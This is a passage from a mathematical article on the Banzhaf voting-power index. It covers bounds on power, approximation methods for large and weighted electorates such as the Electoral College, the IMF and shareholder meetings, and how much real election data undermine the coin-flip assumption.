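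3. The average of S² is the same sum, because the coins are independent and the products of different voters' votes average zero.
4. R² is always 1, so the average of (R − S)² is 1 minus the sum of the squared indices. An average of squares cannot be negative, so the sum is at most 1.

In the game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the squares of the voters' Banzhaf powers add up to (25 + 9 + 9 + 1)/64, or about 0.69. The maximum sum is 1, which a dictatorship reaches.

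At most 10,000 voters can therefore have an index of 0.01 or more, however large the electorate is, since 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. In an electorate of 100 million, at least 99.99% of voters have an index below 0.01.

The argument about winners and losers also works within any group of m voters, so their average index can be at most about √(2/(πm)). This lowers the limit from 10,000 voters to 6,365. A simple majority vote that counts only 6,365 people's votes reaches this limit.

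*Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) uses the limit on the sum of squared indices to prove that the indices of n voters add up to at most √n. For 100 million voters, this limits the average index to 0.0001, which is 25% above the true maximum. Yu tightens the limit on squares, proving that their sum is at most 2/π (about 0.64) plus a constant times the square of the largest index. In a large electorate without powerful voters, the sum of squares therefore cannot be much above 0.64, and simple majority comes close to it.

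### Chow parameters and Fourier coefficients

Much of the mathematical work on these quantities doesn't mention Banzhaf. Computer scientists call the probability that a voter is decisive the voter's influence, and they call the average of x_i × R the voter's Chow parameter or degree-1 Fourier coefficient. For a monotone rule, all three equal β_i.

Fourier analysis describes a voting rule as a sum of simple patterns, much as one can describe a sound as a sum of pure tones. For voting rules, the patterns are products of votes. O'Donnell gives the example of three voters deciding by simple majority, where

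R = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three vote yes, the right side is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If only the third votes no, it is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The coefficients of the single votes are the Banzhaf indices, each 1/2. The last term is a correction that depends on all three votes together. The squares of all the coefficients in such a formula add up to 1, which is another way to see that the squares of the indices add up to at most 1.

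In *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices*, Bennett, De and colleagues (2020) count n + 1 Chow parameters for n voters. The extra parameter is the average of R, which is the share of coalitions that win minus the share that lose. For the game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the parameters are −1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

In the early 1960s, C. K. Chow proved that these n + 1 numbers uniquely identify a weighted voting rule. But Diakonikolas and Pavlou (2019) prove in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* that finding the weights from these numbers is intractable under standard assumptions.

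Research on Chow parameters often measures accuracy differently, which matters for large electorates. Bennett and colleagues measure the distance between the estimated and true lists of indices as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all voters. For 100 million equal voters, an estimate of 0 for everyone is within 0.0001 of each index, but its distance from the true list is about 0.8. A guarantee that the distance is at most 0.1 would therefore be informative. Testing every voter for swings in the same 800,000 or so samples reduces the typical distance to 0.1, or a typical relative error of 12.5% for each voter.

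### The strongest voter under a weighted majority

The limits so far are maximums, but the strongest voter's power also has a minimum if the rule is a weighted simple majority without ties. Under such a rule, the side with more votes wins and the two sides can never have equal totals. If the weights are whole numbers, an odd total rules out ties.

Multiplying each voter's index by the voter's weight and adding up the results gives the average margin of victory, counted in votes rather than people. By Khintchine's inequality, this average is at least 1/√2, or about 0.71, times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large such a sum of products can be, this implies that the squared indices add up to at least 1/2. The largest of the n squared indices is therefore at least 1/(2n), so the strongest voter has an index of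 at least 1/√(2n).

For 100 million voters, this minimum is 0.000071. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio proved in *A robust Khintchine inequality, and algorithms for computing optimal constants* (2012) that the minimum total of 1/2 could be raised by some fixed amount. Fang and Wang raised it to 0.551 in *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound* (2026). The strongest voter's index is therefore at least 0.742/√n, or 0.000074 for 100 million voters.

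Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured that the sum of the squared indices is always at least 2/π. Fang and Wang list the conjecture as still open. If it is true, the strongest of n voters always has an index of at least √(2/(πn)), which is almost exactly what every voter has when votes are equal.

The minimum also limits the number of samples needed. Whatever the weights, estimating the strongest voter's index to within 10% takes at most about 5.2 million samples for 100 million voters, and this limit grows only with the square root of the number of voters. The voter to test is the one with the most votes, because no one has more power.

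None of this holds for quotas well above half. With 100 million equal voters and a two-thirds quota, a voter is decisive when the others cast exactly one yes vote fewer than the quota. Under the coin-flip assumption, the probability of this has about 2.5 million zeros after the decimal point. This is easy to calculate with logarithms, but no feasible number of random samples would contain a swing.

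## Large electorates with unequal votes

The square-root formula for a citizen's index assumes that every voter casts one vote that counts directly. Many large electorates work differently. American citizens elect a president state by state, shareholders have as many votes as shares, and a delegate may carry the votes of thousands of other people. Most voters in these bodies are still alike or nearly alike, which usually makes a good calculation possible.

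### Citizens whose states vote as blocs

A citizen decides a presidential election when two things happen together. The other voters in the state must split evenly, and the state's bloc of electoral votes must be decisive given how the other states vote. Under the coin-flip assumption, people in different states toss separate coins, so the two events are independent and their probabilities multiply:

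citizen's index = (state's β in the Electoral College) × √(2/(π × number of voters in the state)).

The table applies this to two states, using the exact state indices that Matsui and Matsui report for the 1990s apportionment. The numbers of voters are round figures.

| | 54 electoral votes, 10 million voters | 3 electoral votes, 250,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| State's β | 0.46645 | 0.02285 |
| Chance that the other voters split evenly | 0.000252 | 0.001596 |
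| Citizen's index | 1.2 × 10^−4 | 3.6 × 10^−5 |
| Decisive in one election out of | 8,500 | 27,400 |

The citizen of the small state is about six times as likely to decide their state's result, but the large state's bloc is 20 times as likely to decide the election, so the citizen of the large state has 3.2 times as much power. In a direct national vote with 100 million voters, both would have an index of 8.0 × 10^−5. Compared with a direct vote, the Electoral College therefore raises the power of the large state's citizen and lowers that of the small state's citizen.

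Banzhaf did the same two-step calculation in 1968 with the weights and populations of the 1960 census. The 3.312 in his title is the power of a New Yorker divided by that of a resident of the District of Columbia. New York had about 74 times the population of Alaska, but a voter's chance of swinging the state falls with the square root of its population, so a New Yorker's chance was about one ninth of an Alaskan's. New York's 43 electoral votes were about 15.5 times as powerful as Alaska's three, which made the New Yorker 1.8 times as powerful as the Alaskan.

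Banzhaf used census populations because they determine how many electoral votes a state gets, but the formula requires the number of people who vote. If two states have the same population and number of electoral votes, but 40% of residents vote in the first and 60% in the second, each voter in the first has 22% more power.

Large states have an advantage because they vote as blocs. Banzhaf illustrates this with a few people in a big district who must all vote for whatever the majority of them prefers. In a group of three, each member decides the group's three votes half the time, and so controls 1.5 times as many votes on average as an ordinary voter. In a group of nine the figure is 2.46, and for larger groups it grows with the square root of the group's size.

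The multiplication is no longer exact when one ballot counts in two contests. Under a proposed district plan, each state would choose two electors statewide and one in each congressional district. Banzhaf calculated a citizen's power through the state and through the district and added the two. By this calculation, voters in Alaska, Nevada and Wyoming would have more than two and a half times the power of those in New York and California. The sum is only an approximation, because the same ballots determine the state and district results, which are therefore not independent.

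### Owen's bell curve

Shareholders' meetings can have thousands of voters, with varied weights that have many digits, so a formula and an exact table may both be impractical. In the 1970s the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed approximating the other voters' total vote with a normal distribution (the bell curve). *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* (Leech, 2002) describes the method, which has four steps for the Banzhaf index of voter i.

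1. Add up the weights of all the other voters and halve the sum. This is μ, the average number of yes votes they cast.
2. Add up the squares of the same weights, take the square root and halve it. This is σ, the standard deviation of their yes votes, because a voter of weight w contributes a variance of w²/4.
3. Treat the others' total as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
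4. Calculate the probability that this total lies between q − w_i and q, which is Φ((q − μ)/σ) − Φ((q − w_i − μ)/σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For the state with 54 electoral votes, the other members have 484 votes, so μ is 242. The squares of their weights add up to 7,280, so σ is 42.7. The state is decisive when the others cast between 216 and 269 yes votes, and the normal distribution gives this a probability of 0.473. The exact index is 0.466, so the estimate is 1.4% too high. For a state with three votes, the estimate is 0.0237 and the exact index is 0.0229, so the estimate is 3.8% too high.

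The two sums need to be calculated only once, because each voter's own weight can be subtracted afterwards. A computer can therefore handle a million shareholders in about a second.

The method is least accurate when one voter is much larger than the rest. Leech applied it to the IMF when it had 178 members and the United States had 17.55% of the votes. For simple-majority decisions, the estimated index was less than 1% off for the United States, but 35% too high for Japan and more than 25% too high for every other member. The total vote of the members other than Japan follows two bell curves, one for each way the United States can vote, with a dip between them where the quota lies. A single curve fills in the dip and makes close votes look more common than they are.

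### Leech's separate treatment of the largest voters

Leech's modification keeps the bell curve for the small voters and enumerates the large ones.

1. Choose the m voters with the largest weights.
2. Go through all 2^m ways in which they can vote, each of which has probability 1/2^m.
3. In each case, subtract the weights of those voting yes from the quota, and apply Owen's formula to the small voters alone.
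4. Average the results.

For one of the m large voters, the program goes through the choices of the other m − 1 only.

For the state with three electoral votes, treating only the largest state separately reduces the error from 3.8% to 0.5%. If the largest state votes no, the three-vote state is decisive when the remaining 49 members cast between 267 and 269 yes votes, which has a probability of about 0.0226. If the largest state votes yes, they must cast between 213 and 215, which has a probability of about 0.0233. The average of the two probabilities is 0.0230.

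The next table shows Leech's errors for the absolute index in the IMF.

| Member | Share of votes | m = 0 (Owen) | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.55% | +0.92% | +0.92% | +0.09% | +0.01% |
| Japan | 6.30% | +35.11% | −3.47% | −0.36% | −0.04% |
| Netherlands | 2.45% | +28.18% | −3.47% | −0.19% | −0.02% |
| Marshall Islands | 0.01% | +27.38% | −3.29% | −0.20% | −0.02% |

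Leech measured these errors against his own result for m = 15, not against exact values, so they show how quickly the method converges. Normalising the indices changes the errors. Owen's method gives a nearly correct absolute index for the United States, but its normalised share is 17% too low because the overestimates for everyone else inflate the total.

A second example shows why a small m can mislead. Leech drew random weights for 100 voters from a very skewed distribution. The largest voter had 29% of the votes, and the quota was 55%. For the sixth-largest voter, the error in the absolute index was 25% with Owen's method, 6% at m = 1, 18% at m = 2, 23% at m = 4 and 0.5% at m = 8. Because the error does not shrink steadily as m grows, it is safer to raise m until several successive results agree.

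The running time doubles with each voter added to the large group but grows only in proportion to the number of small voters. With m = 15 there are 32,768 cases, which is manageable even with thousands of shareholders. Leech used the method on British companies with more than 400 shareholders. It is no longer needed for the IMF, because the exact table takes seconds to compute.

In *A Heuristic Approximation Method for the Banzhaf Index for Voting Games*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings apply the bell curve separately to the coalitions of each size, which lets them handle rules with several quotas. The average error was 15% with one quota and 30% with five, so the method is suitable only for rough comparisons.

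### One shareholder with 10% and a million small ones

Suppose a million people own one share each in a company, and one investor owns the other 111,111 shares, about 10% of the total. A motion needs 555,556 of the 1,111,111 votes to pass.

The large holder is decisive when between 444,445 and 555,555 of the small holders vote yes. On average 500,000 do, with a standard deviation of 500, so the large holder fails to be decisive only if the number of yes votes among them is at least 111 standard deviations from the average. The probability of that is about 10^−2,689, so the index is 1 for practical purposes.

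A small holder is decisive if the large holder votes yes and exactly 444,444 of the other 999,999 small holders do too, or if the large holder votes no and exactly 555,555 of those other small holders vote yes. The two counts are equally likely, and the small holder's index is about e^−6,193, or 10^−2,690.

Sampling finds a swing for the large holder in every sample and none for any small holder, so it reports 1 and 0.

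Owen's method is badly wrong here. It includes the large holder in the normal approximation and gives each small holder an index of 7 × 10^−6, which means being decisive in one vote in 139,000. Leech's modification with m = 1 gives about 10^−2,684. This is roughly 300,000 times too high, because the normal distribution approximates the extreme tails of a binomial distribution poorly, but the error makes no practical difference.

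The large holder can be decisive almost always with far less than 10% of the votes. A holder with 2,000 shares against a million single-share holders has 0.2% of the votes and is decisive whenever the small holders' yes votes fall within about two standard deviations of half, which happens 95% of the time.

A limit theorem by Dubey and Shapley, described in Leech's *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies* (2010), simplifies the calculation when there are several large holders. In the limit, the small holders are so numerous that their votes split exactly in half, so one can drop them, subtract half their votes from the quota and compute the index for the large holders alone. With the 10% investor, the quota falls from just over 50% to just over 5%, which makes the investor a dictator. If one holder has 30%, another has 10% and the small holders have the remaining 60%, a quota of 51% becomes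 21%, and the 30% holder has all the power.

Leech compared this limit with indices for two companies listed in London, and it worked well for only one of them.

| Company | Largest holder's votes | Largest holder's normalised index | Same, from the limit theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conder Group | 35.3% | 92.2% | 99.1% |
| Aurora | 2.9% | 3.0% | 7.4% |

He knew the holdings of only the 18 largest shareholders in Conder and the 38 largest in Aurora. He assumed that the rest were as large as they could be, which gave 78 holders in Conder and 176 in Aurora. With thousands of smaller holders, Conder's first figure would be closer to the limit. In Aurora, no holder is large compared with the random variation in everyone else's votes, which the theorem leaves out.

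### Delegated votes

In some organisations a member can hand a vote to someone else, who then casts both. After a single transfer, the delegate's new index is exactly the sum of the two old ones. With everyone else's votes fixed, the pair is decisive as a unit if the motion passes when both vote yes and fails when both vote no. The two members' separate chances of being decisive, with the other equally likely to vote yes or no, add up to 1 if the pair is decisive and 0 otherwise, because the terms in which only one of them votes yes cancel. If voter D in the game with quota 6 and weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 delegates to A, the game becomes [6; 5, 3, 2] and A's index rises from 5/8 to 6/8.

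With many transfers, the delegate's index no longer equals the sum of the voters' separate indices, because each transfer changes the indices of those who have yet to delegate. Suppose 10,000 people in an electorate of 100 million, whose separate indices add up to 0.80, give their votes to one delegate. The delegate is decisive when the other voters are within one standard deviation, or 5,000 votes, of an even split, so the delegate's index is 0.68. The people who delegated have an index of 0. Everybody else's index falls by 39%, from 0.00008 to 0.000048, because an ordinary voter is now decisive only when the other ordinary voters are exactly 5,000 votes from an even split.

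If the delegate must instead vote as the majority of the 10,000 wishes, the election has two stages, so each member's index is 0.008 × 0.68, or about 0.0054. That is 68 times the index a member would have voting alone, which is Banzhaf's bloc effect on a larger scale.

Splitting a holding among several names is the reverse of delegation. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) prove in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that it is NP-hard to tell whether a voter can gain power this way. By the rule for a single transfer, splitting a holding in two does not change its total absolute Banzhaf power, so the voter can gain only in the normalised index, and by at most a factor of two.

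### When votes can stand in for power

It would save all this work if a voter's share of the votes were close enough to the share of power. In 1952 Penrose gave an approximation under which it is. If the quota is half of all the votes and no weight is large, voter i is decisive when the others' total falls in a window of width w_i at the top of the bell curve, where the curve is nearly flat. The probability is the width times the height, or

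β_i ≈ w_i × √(2/(π × the sum of all squared weights)).

Power is then proportional to weight. With equal weights, the expression reduces to the square-root formula.

Penrose's limit theorem says that the ratio of two voters' indices approaches the ratio of their weights as the electorate grows. Penrose never proved it, and it isn't always true. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, give a counterexample. If 100 voters have two votes each and one voter has a single vote, all 101 have equal power under simple majority. If another voter with two votes joins, the single vote never affects the outcome. As more two-vote voters join, the ratio of the single-vote voter's power to a two-vote voter's power keeps alternating between 1 and 0, so it never approaches the weight ratio of 1/2.

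Lindner and Machover prove the theorem for a quota of one half when the weights are whole numbers with finitely many distinct values, and the values that occur infinitely often have no common factor greater than 1. The counterexample violates the second condition because 2 is the only weight that occurs infinitely often. Lindner and Machover consider such cases contrived and conjecture that the theorem almost always holds.

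Their results for real voting bodies support this. Under a proposed rule for a 27-state EU Council with a 60% quota, every state's share of the power was within 1% of its share of the votes. In the Electoral College of the 1970s, a refined version of Penrose's formula overestimated power by 6% for the state with 45 votes and by 3% for the states with three.

Banzhaf likewise treated power as proportional to weight when he analysed a plan to divide each state's electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote. Each citizen would in effect cast a small fraction of an electoral vote, and he took that fraction as the measure of power. New York had 74 times Alaska's population but only 43 electoral votes to Alaska's three, so an Alaskan would have had about five times the power of a New Yorker. Treating power as proportional to weight is a good approximation for tens of millions of voters whose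 weights differ by a factor of five.

Votes are a worse guide to power when the quota isn't 50%. *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold* (Lindner and Owen, 2007) proves that the theorem can then fail for the Banzhaf index. In a large body where half the members have two votes, half have one, and a motion needs 85% of the votes, each vote total near the quota is three times as likely as the next higher one. Let g be the probability that the whole body casts exactly q yes votes.

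- For a member with one vote, g is the average of the chances that the others cast q and q − 1 votes. The second is three times the first, so it is 1.5g, and this is the member's index.
- For a member with two votes, g is the average of the chances of q and q − 2, which are in the ratio 1 to 9. The chance of q is therefore g/5, and the index is the sum of the chances of q − 1 and q − 2, or (3 + 9) × g/5 = 2.4g.

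A member with two votes has 1.6 times the power of a member with one, no matter how many members there are. Power is also spread more evenly than votes under the EU's Nice Treaty rule, which has a quota of about 75%. In Lindner and Machover's figures, Germany's share of the power is 10% below its share of the votes, and Malta's is 10% above.

For a single body, an error bound is more useful than a limit theorem. Kurz (2018) proves such a bound for certain indices in *Approximating Power by Weights*. If Δ is the largest voter's share of the votes and q is the quota as a fraction of the total, the absolute differences between voters' shares of power and of votes add up to at most 4Δ/min(q, 1 − q). With a largest share of 1% and a quota of one half, this total is at most 8 percentage points.

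This bound applies to indices whose values could themselves serve as weights for the same voting rule, and the Banzhaf index has this property only in a special class called spherically separable games. For the 10% investor, the bound would allow a total difference of 0.8, but the actual total is 1.8, because the investor has 90 points more power than votes and the small holders have 90 points less. Changing the constant would not fix the bound, since at any quota other than one half, the gap between power and votes in the body with two-vote and one-vote members stays fixed as Δ shrinks to zero.

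Kurz wrote there that he knew of no example that would rule out a similar bound at a quota of exactly one half, but he gave one the same year in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (Kurz, 2018). It has a main holder with 2n² votes and 2n³ holders with one vote each. For n = 100, the main holder has 20,000 votes and the others have two million in total, so it holds about 1% of the votes but at least 98% of the normalised power. As n increases, its share of the votes approaches zero and its share of the power approaches 100%.

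Kurz's example also undercuts the argument in Leech's 2010 paper that power approaches weight as the Laakso–Taagepera index rises. This index is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares, and political scientists use it as the "effective number" of parties. In Kurz's example with n = 100, the effective number of holders is about 10,000, but one holder has nearly all the power.

In *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) study how large the ratio of the big players' combined power to their combined share of the votes can get, where a big player is anyone with more than one vote. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the ratio never exceeds 2. For the Banzhaf index, normalised or absolute, it has no upper limit. In their example, one player has 3,200 votes and 64,000 others have one each. The big player has 1/21 of the votes and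 a Banzhaf index of practically 1, so the ratio is about 21, and larger examples of the same kind raise it further without limit. The two indices also differ sharply for the 10% investor, whose Shapley–Shubik index is only about 0.11.

Each of these examples has a holder whose weight is large compared with the standard deviation of everyone else's votes, but small compared with their total. This standard deviation is the σ in Owen's method and is easy to compute from the list of weights. In Kurz's example, the main holder's weight is 28σ. In the Electoral College, the largest state's weight is 1.3σ, and power per vote varies by only 13%.

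Kurz conjectures that at a quota of one half the total difference is at most a constant times Δ times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. He checked this numerically for bodies of up to 1,000 voters with two different weights, but has not proved it. If true, the conjecture would justify Banzhaf's shortcut for the proportional plan, where each citizen has a tiny share of the votes and the weights differ by a factor of about five. It would give no useful guarantee for the 10% investor, whose weight is 111,111 times that of a small holder.

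## How much the answer depends on the coin-flip assumption

A Banzhaf figure can mislead because the calculation is inaccurate, which more samples or more digits will fix. It can also mislead because people may not vote like fair coins, and more computing doesn't fix that. For 100 million voters with one vote each, the square-root formula is accurate to within a few parts in a billion. But if each voter's chance of voting yes is 50.01% instead of 50%, the chance of being decisive falls to about a seventh of the formula's value.

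### A slightly biased coin

Suppose every other voter independently votes yes with probability 0.5 + d. A voter is still decisive when the other n − 1 people split evenly, with j = (n − 1)/2 on each side. Each particular even split now has probability ((0.5 + d)(0.5 − d))^j instead of (1/4)^j. The number of even splits hasn't changed, so the chance of being decisive is β multiplied by

(1 − 4d²)^j ≈ e^(−2nd²).

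| Voters | d = 0.0001 | d = 0.001 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10,001 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 100,000,001 | 0.14 | 10^−87 | 10^−8,688 |

With 100 million voters, a bias of 0.0001 moves the average yes vote by 10,000, or two standard deviations, and a bias of 0.001 moves it by 20 standard deviations. A bias d starts to matter when it moves the average by about one standard deviation, which happens at d = 1/(2√n) for n voters. That is five percentage points for 100 voters but only 0.005 points for 100 million.

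Small voting bodies are much less sensitive to the coin-flip assumption than large electorates. In a game with quota 6, where voters A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, raising everyone's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60% changes A's chance of being decisive from 0.625 to 0.624. The chance rises from 0.375 to 0.384 for B and C, and from 0.125 to 0.144 for D.

The square-root law needs independent votes and an average probability of voting yes of almost exactly one half, but individual voters can lean strongly either way. Suppose half of them vote yes with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, all independently. The average is still one half, but the total varies less than with fair coins, so an even split is more likely. With 100 million voters, each would be decisive with a probability of about 1 in 7,500 instead of 1 in 12,500.

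The philosopher Jason Brennan used the biased coin to argue that voting is nearly pointless. Barnett, in *Why You Should Vote*, quotes his example of an election with 122,293,322 voters, each of whom supports the better candidate with probability 50.5%. Although her victory is worth $33 billion, the expected value of one vote for her is $4.77 × 10^−2650. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), points out that Brennan used the same model as Banzhaf, but with the very narrow peak of the vote distribution slightly to one side of a tie instead of exactly on it.

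### An uncertain bias

Nobody knows the average probability of a yes vote to within 0.005 before an election, so a more realistic model treats it as uncertain. Let p be the probability of a yes vote, shared by all voters, and let f be its probability density. A simulation would first draw p from f and then, for each voter, toss a coin that gives yes with probability p.

An even split is likely only if p is within a few multiples of 1/(2√n) of one half. For a large electorate that band is so narrow that f is practically constant across it. The chance of being decisive is therefore f(1/2) times what it would be if p were equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. In that case every number of yes votes from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely, so an even split has probability exactly 1/n. This gives

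chance of being decisive ≈ f(1/2)/n.

If p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 45% and 55%, f(1/2) is 10. With 100 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in 10 million, about 1/800 of the Banzhaf index.

This result is far less sensitive to a shift away from 50% than the one for a known bias. If a forecast gives one side 50% of the vote with a standard error of 3 points, the bell curve gives a 13.3/n chance that a vote is decisive. The chance is 10.6/n for a forecast of 52% and 3.3/n for 55%. (Gelman and colleagues' 2004 paper gives 1.84/n for the 52% case, but its formula gives 10.6/n.) A five-point shift cuts the chance to a quarter, whereas with a known bias a shift of a tenth of a point divides it by 10^87.

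The difference is even larger for quotas above one half. With fair coins, a voter among 100 million is practically never decisive under a two-thirds quota. If p is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance is one in 100 million at any quota, equal to each voter's Shapley–Shubik index.

Neither independent coin-flip voting nor a shared yes-probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 describes real votes well. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* shows that the first makes every result extremely close, while the second makes a 99% result as likely as a 53% one.

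Ord gives a lower limit that doesn't require choosing f. He assumes only that the forecast for one side's vote share has a single peak. At least one side of the 50% mark doesn't contain the peak, so the probabilities there never fall toward the middle. The outcomes on that side have a total probability of at least u, the underdog's chance of winning. There are n/2 of them, so their average probability is at least 2u/n, and a tie is at least as likely as that average. With 100 million voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, each voter has at least a 1 in 500 million chance of being decisive.

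The limit is weak in one-sided contests. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, notes that the chance of a tied presidential vote in California is far below one in 20 million, even though at most about 20 million people vote there.

### Margins in real elections

A voter's chance of being decisive is always about 1/n times the density of the vote share at 50%. This chance can be proportional to 1/√n only if the density grows in proportion to √n, which means that larger elections have to be much closer in percentage terms. With 10 million coin-tossing voters, the average margin of victory would be 0.025% of the vote.

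Gelman and his co-authors tested this prediction on presidential results in every state from 1960 to 2000. They plotted each margin, as a proportion of the vote, against the number of voters and fitted a curve of the form c × n^α. Coin tosses imply α = −0.5, and α = 0 would mean that size makes no difference. The best-fitting α was −0.16. The test was lenient because c could take any value, so only the shape of the curve had to match the coin-flip model, not the size of the margins.

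California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. Under the square-root rule, California's typical margin would be 16% of Vermont's, but with an exponent of −0.16 it would be 56%.

They repeated the analysis on five other sets of elections:

- lower houses of US state legislatures, 1984–90
- US state senates, 1984–90
- the US House of Representatives, 1896–1992
- the US Senate, 1988–96
- European national elections, 1950–98

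They left out contests in which the loser got less than 10%. In all five sets the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Their overall estimate was about −0.1, which makes the chance of a decisive vote proportional to about n^−0.9, much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

They also ran a simulation to find out why the square-root rule fails. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted every year's results so that the national average was 50%, and assigned the districts to states at random. This removed the swings in opinion shared across a nation, region or state. The best-fitting exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-flip value. The rule therefore fails because of swings shared by many voters, which don't average out as the electorate grows.

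This evidence is indirect because it concerns margins rather than ties. It also comes entirely from popular elections, so it doesn't show how members of a council or a board vote.

Gelman and his co-authors show that the result hardly changes when courts and recounts settle close elections, as in Florida in 2000. This answers the objection that such disputes mean no single vote ever decides a large election. Suppose a million people vote and the outcome is in dispute whenever the vote share is within half a point of 50%, a range of 10,000 possible totals. Within that range, each extra vote raises a candidate's chance of winning by 1/10,000 on average, but the total is 10,000 times as likely to fall somewhere in the range as on an exact tie. The product is again f(1/2)/n.

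### Estimates for presidential elections

Forecasts can supply f for a particular election. For a US presidential election, they replace fair coins at both stages of the calculation, and the results of the two stages are then no longer independent. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) used economic and polling data in a forecasting model with separate national, regional and state errors. It estimated that in close elections such as 1992, a single vote had about a one in 10 million chance of deciding the outcome, and that this chance varied by a factor of about ten between states.

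In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) simulated the 2008 election 10,000 times using the latest polls. The average voter had a one in 60 million chance of being decisive, and voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a one in 10 million chance. Under the coin-flip assumption, the chance was one in 8,500 for a voter in a large state and one in 27,400 for a voter in a small state.

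Such estimates are reliable only where a tie is plausible. Replacing the bell curve with a distribution that makes extreme results more likely barely changed the figure for Ohio, from 3.4 × 10^−8 to 3.1 × 10^−8. But it raised the figure for the District of Columbia, where the Democrats win by a huge margin, from 5 × 10^−85 to 2 × 10^−12.

The forecaster who publishes as pakremp applied the same method to 2016 and estimated chances ranging from about one in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado to one in 30 billion in Wyoming and Oklahoma.

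*The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) starts from Nate Silver's forecast, in which one more percentage point for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania, or about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of winning the presidency by about two points. One extra vote there therefore had about a 1 in 3.4 million chance of changing the outcome, and an average American vote had about a 1 in 28 million chance. A week before the election, a commenter who was more certain about the Pennsylvania result calculated 1 in 874,000, and Neyman replied that his own estimate was by then about 1 in a million.

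Using a different forecast thus changes the answer by a factor of about four in a close state, far less than the factor of hundreds or thousands that comes from replacing a forecast with fair coins.

The electoral system also affects how often results are close. Geruso and Spears (2020) find in *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College* that extremely narrow margins are very likely under the Electoral College but would not occur under a comparable national popular vote.

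### A measure of rules, not a forecast

Defenders of the index, including Felsenthal and Machover in a 2003 reply to earlier critics, say it was never meant to predict elections. In 1995 the European Union gave Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom ten votes each in its Council. The rule made the four equal in the way that citizens are equal before the law, but nobody expected them to have equal influence, because influence also depends on diplomacy and on what each government wants.

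Felsenthal and Machover, like Banzhaf, want to isolate the power that comes from the voting rule alone, so they disregard everything known about the members' opinions. This leaves no reason to consider any of the 2^n ways of voting more likely than another. They describe the purpose as "not descriptive but prescriptive".

Gelman and his co-authors accept that a constitution should ignore passing political preferences. For example, nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because its elections are one-sided. But they object that a model can treat all voters alike without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, because it can allow votes to be correlated. In such models, the probability that one vote is decisive can scale anywhere from 1/√n to 1/n, where n is the number of voters.

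Felsenthal and Machover can answer that the 2^n combinations of votes are the finest distinctions the voting rule allows, whereas a single vote share covers many combinations. Treating the combinations as equally likely is a reasonable convention for describing rules, but it isn't evidence that people vote independently.

They also make a stronger claim, which the convention doesn't support. They write that the index is the best available estimate of members' actual power over the long term, because future issues and preferences are unknown. This is a forecast, and the election data count against it, at least for large electorates. We have good reason to expect that many people's opinions will swing together in 2050, even though we may not know which way.

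The reply justifies using a computed figure when the question is about the voting rule itself. Luxembourg's index of 0 in the 1958 Council doesn't depend on any assumption about opinions, because no combination of votes made it decisive. Likewise, B and C in the small game have equal power whatever probability of voting yes the members share. Comparing two draft sets of weights for a council is also legitimate, provided everyone understands the result as a property of the drafts.

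Some experimental evidence supports using the index this way. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people traded votes in supervised online chat rooms that kept other political influences to a minimum. Two standard power indices matched the measured power of the blocs of votes, but the blocs' vote shares did not.

The reply does not justify using these figures as predictions. One in 12,500 is not a citizen's actual chance of deciding a national referendum, and people can't use it to judge whether voting is worth the trouble or where a campaign should spend its money. Similarly, the tiny index of the United States in the IMF at the 85% quota does not measure how often it decides real motions.

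Comparisons between citizens of different states also depend on the coin-flip assumption if they are meant to describe real influence. If the chance of a tied state falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the state indices stay the same, the large-state citizen who had 3.2 times the power of a small-state citizen has only about half the small-state citizen's power. The large-state advantage that gave Banzhaf his title comes from this assumption.

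The hardest case is choosing weights for a council whose members represent populations of different sizes. Penrose argued that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million. If the chance of a decisive vote falls as n^−0.9, the larger nation would need 63 times as many votes to give citizens of both nations equal power. If the chance falls as 1/n, it would need 100 times as many. Gelman and his co-authors favor weights in proportion to population as the simplest rule that is roughly fair.

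*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* bases its proposal on the square-root law, though it acknowledges that a citizen's power is proportional to 1/n when everyone in a state votes the same way. According to *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, the best weight lies somewhere between the square-root and proportional rules, and only data can show where. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) chooses council weights under the Curie–Weiss model, a physics model of magnets that allows votes within a group to be correlated.

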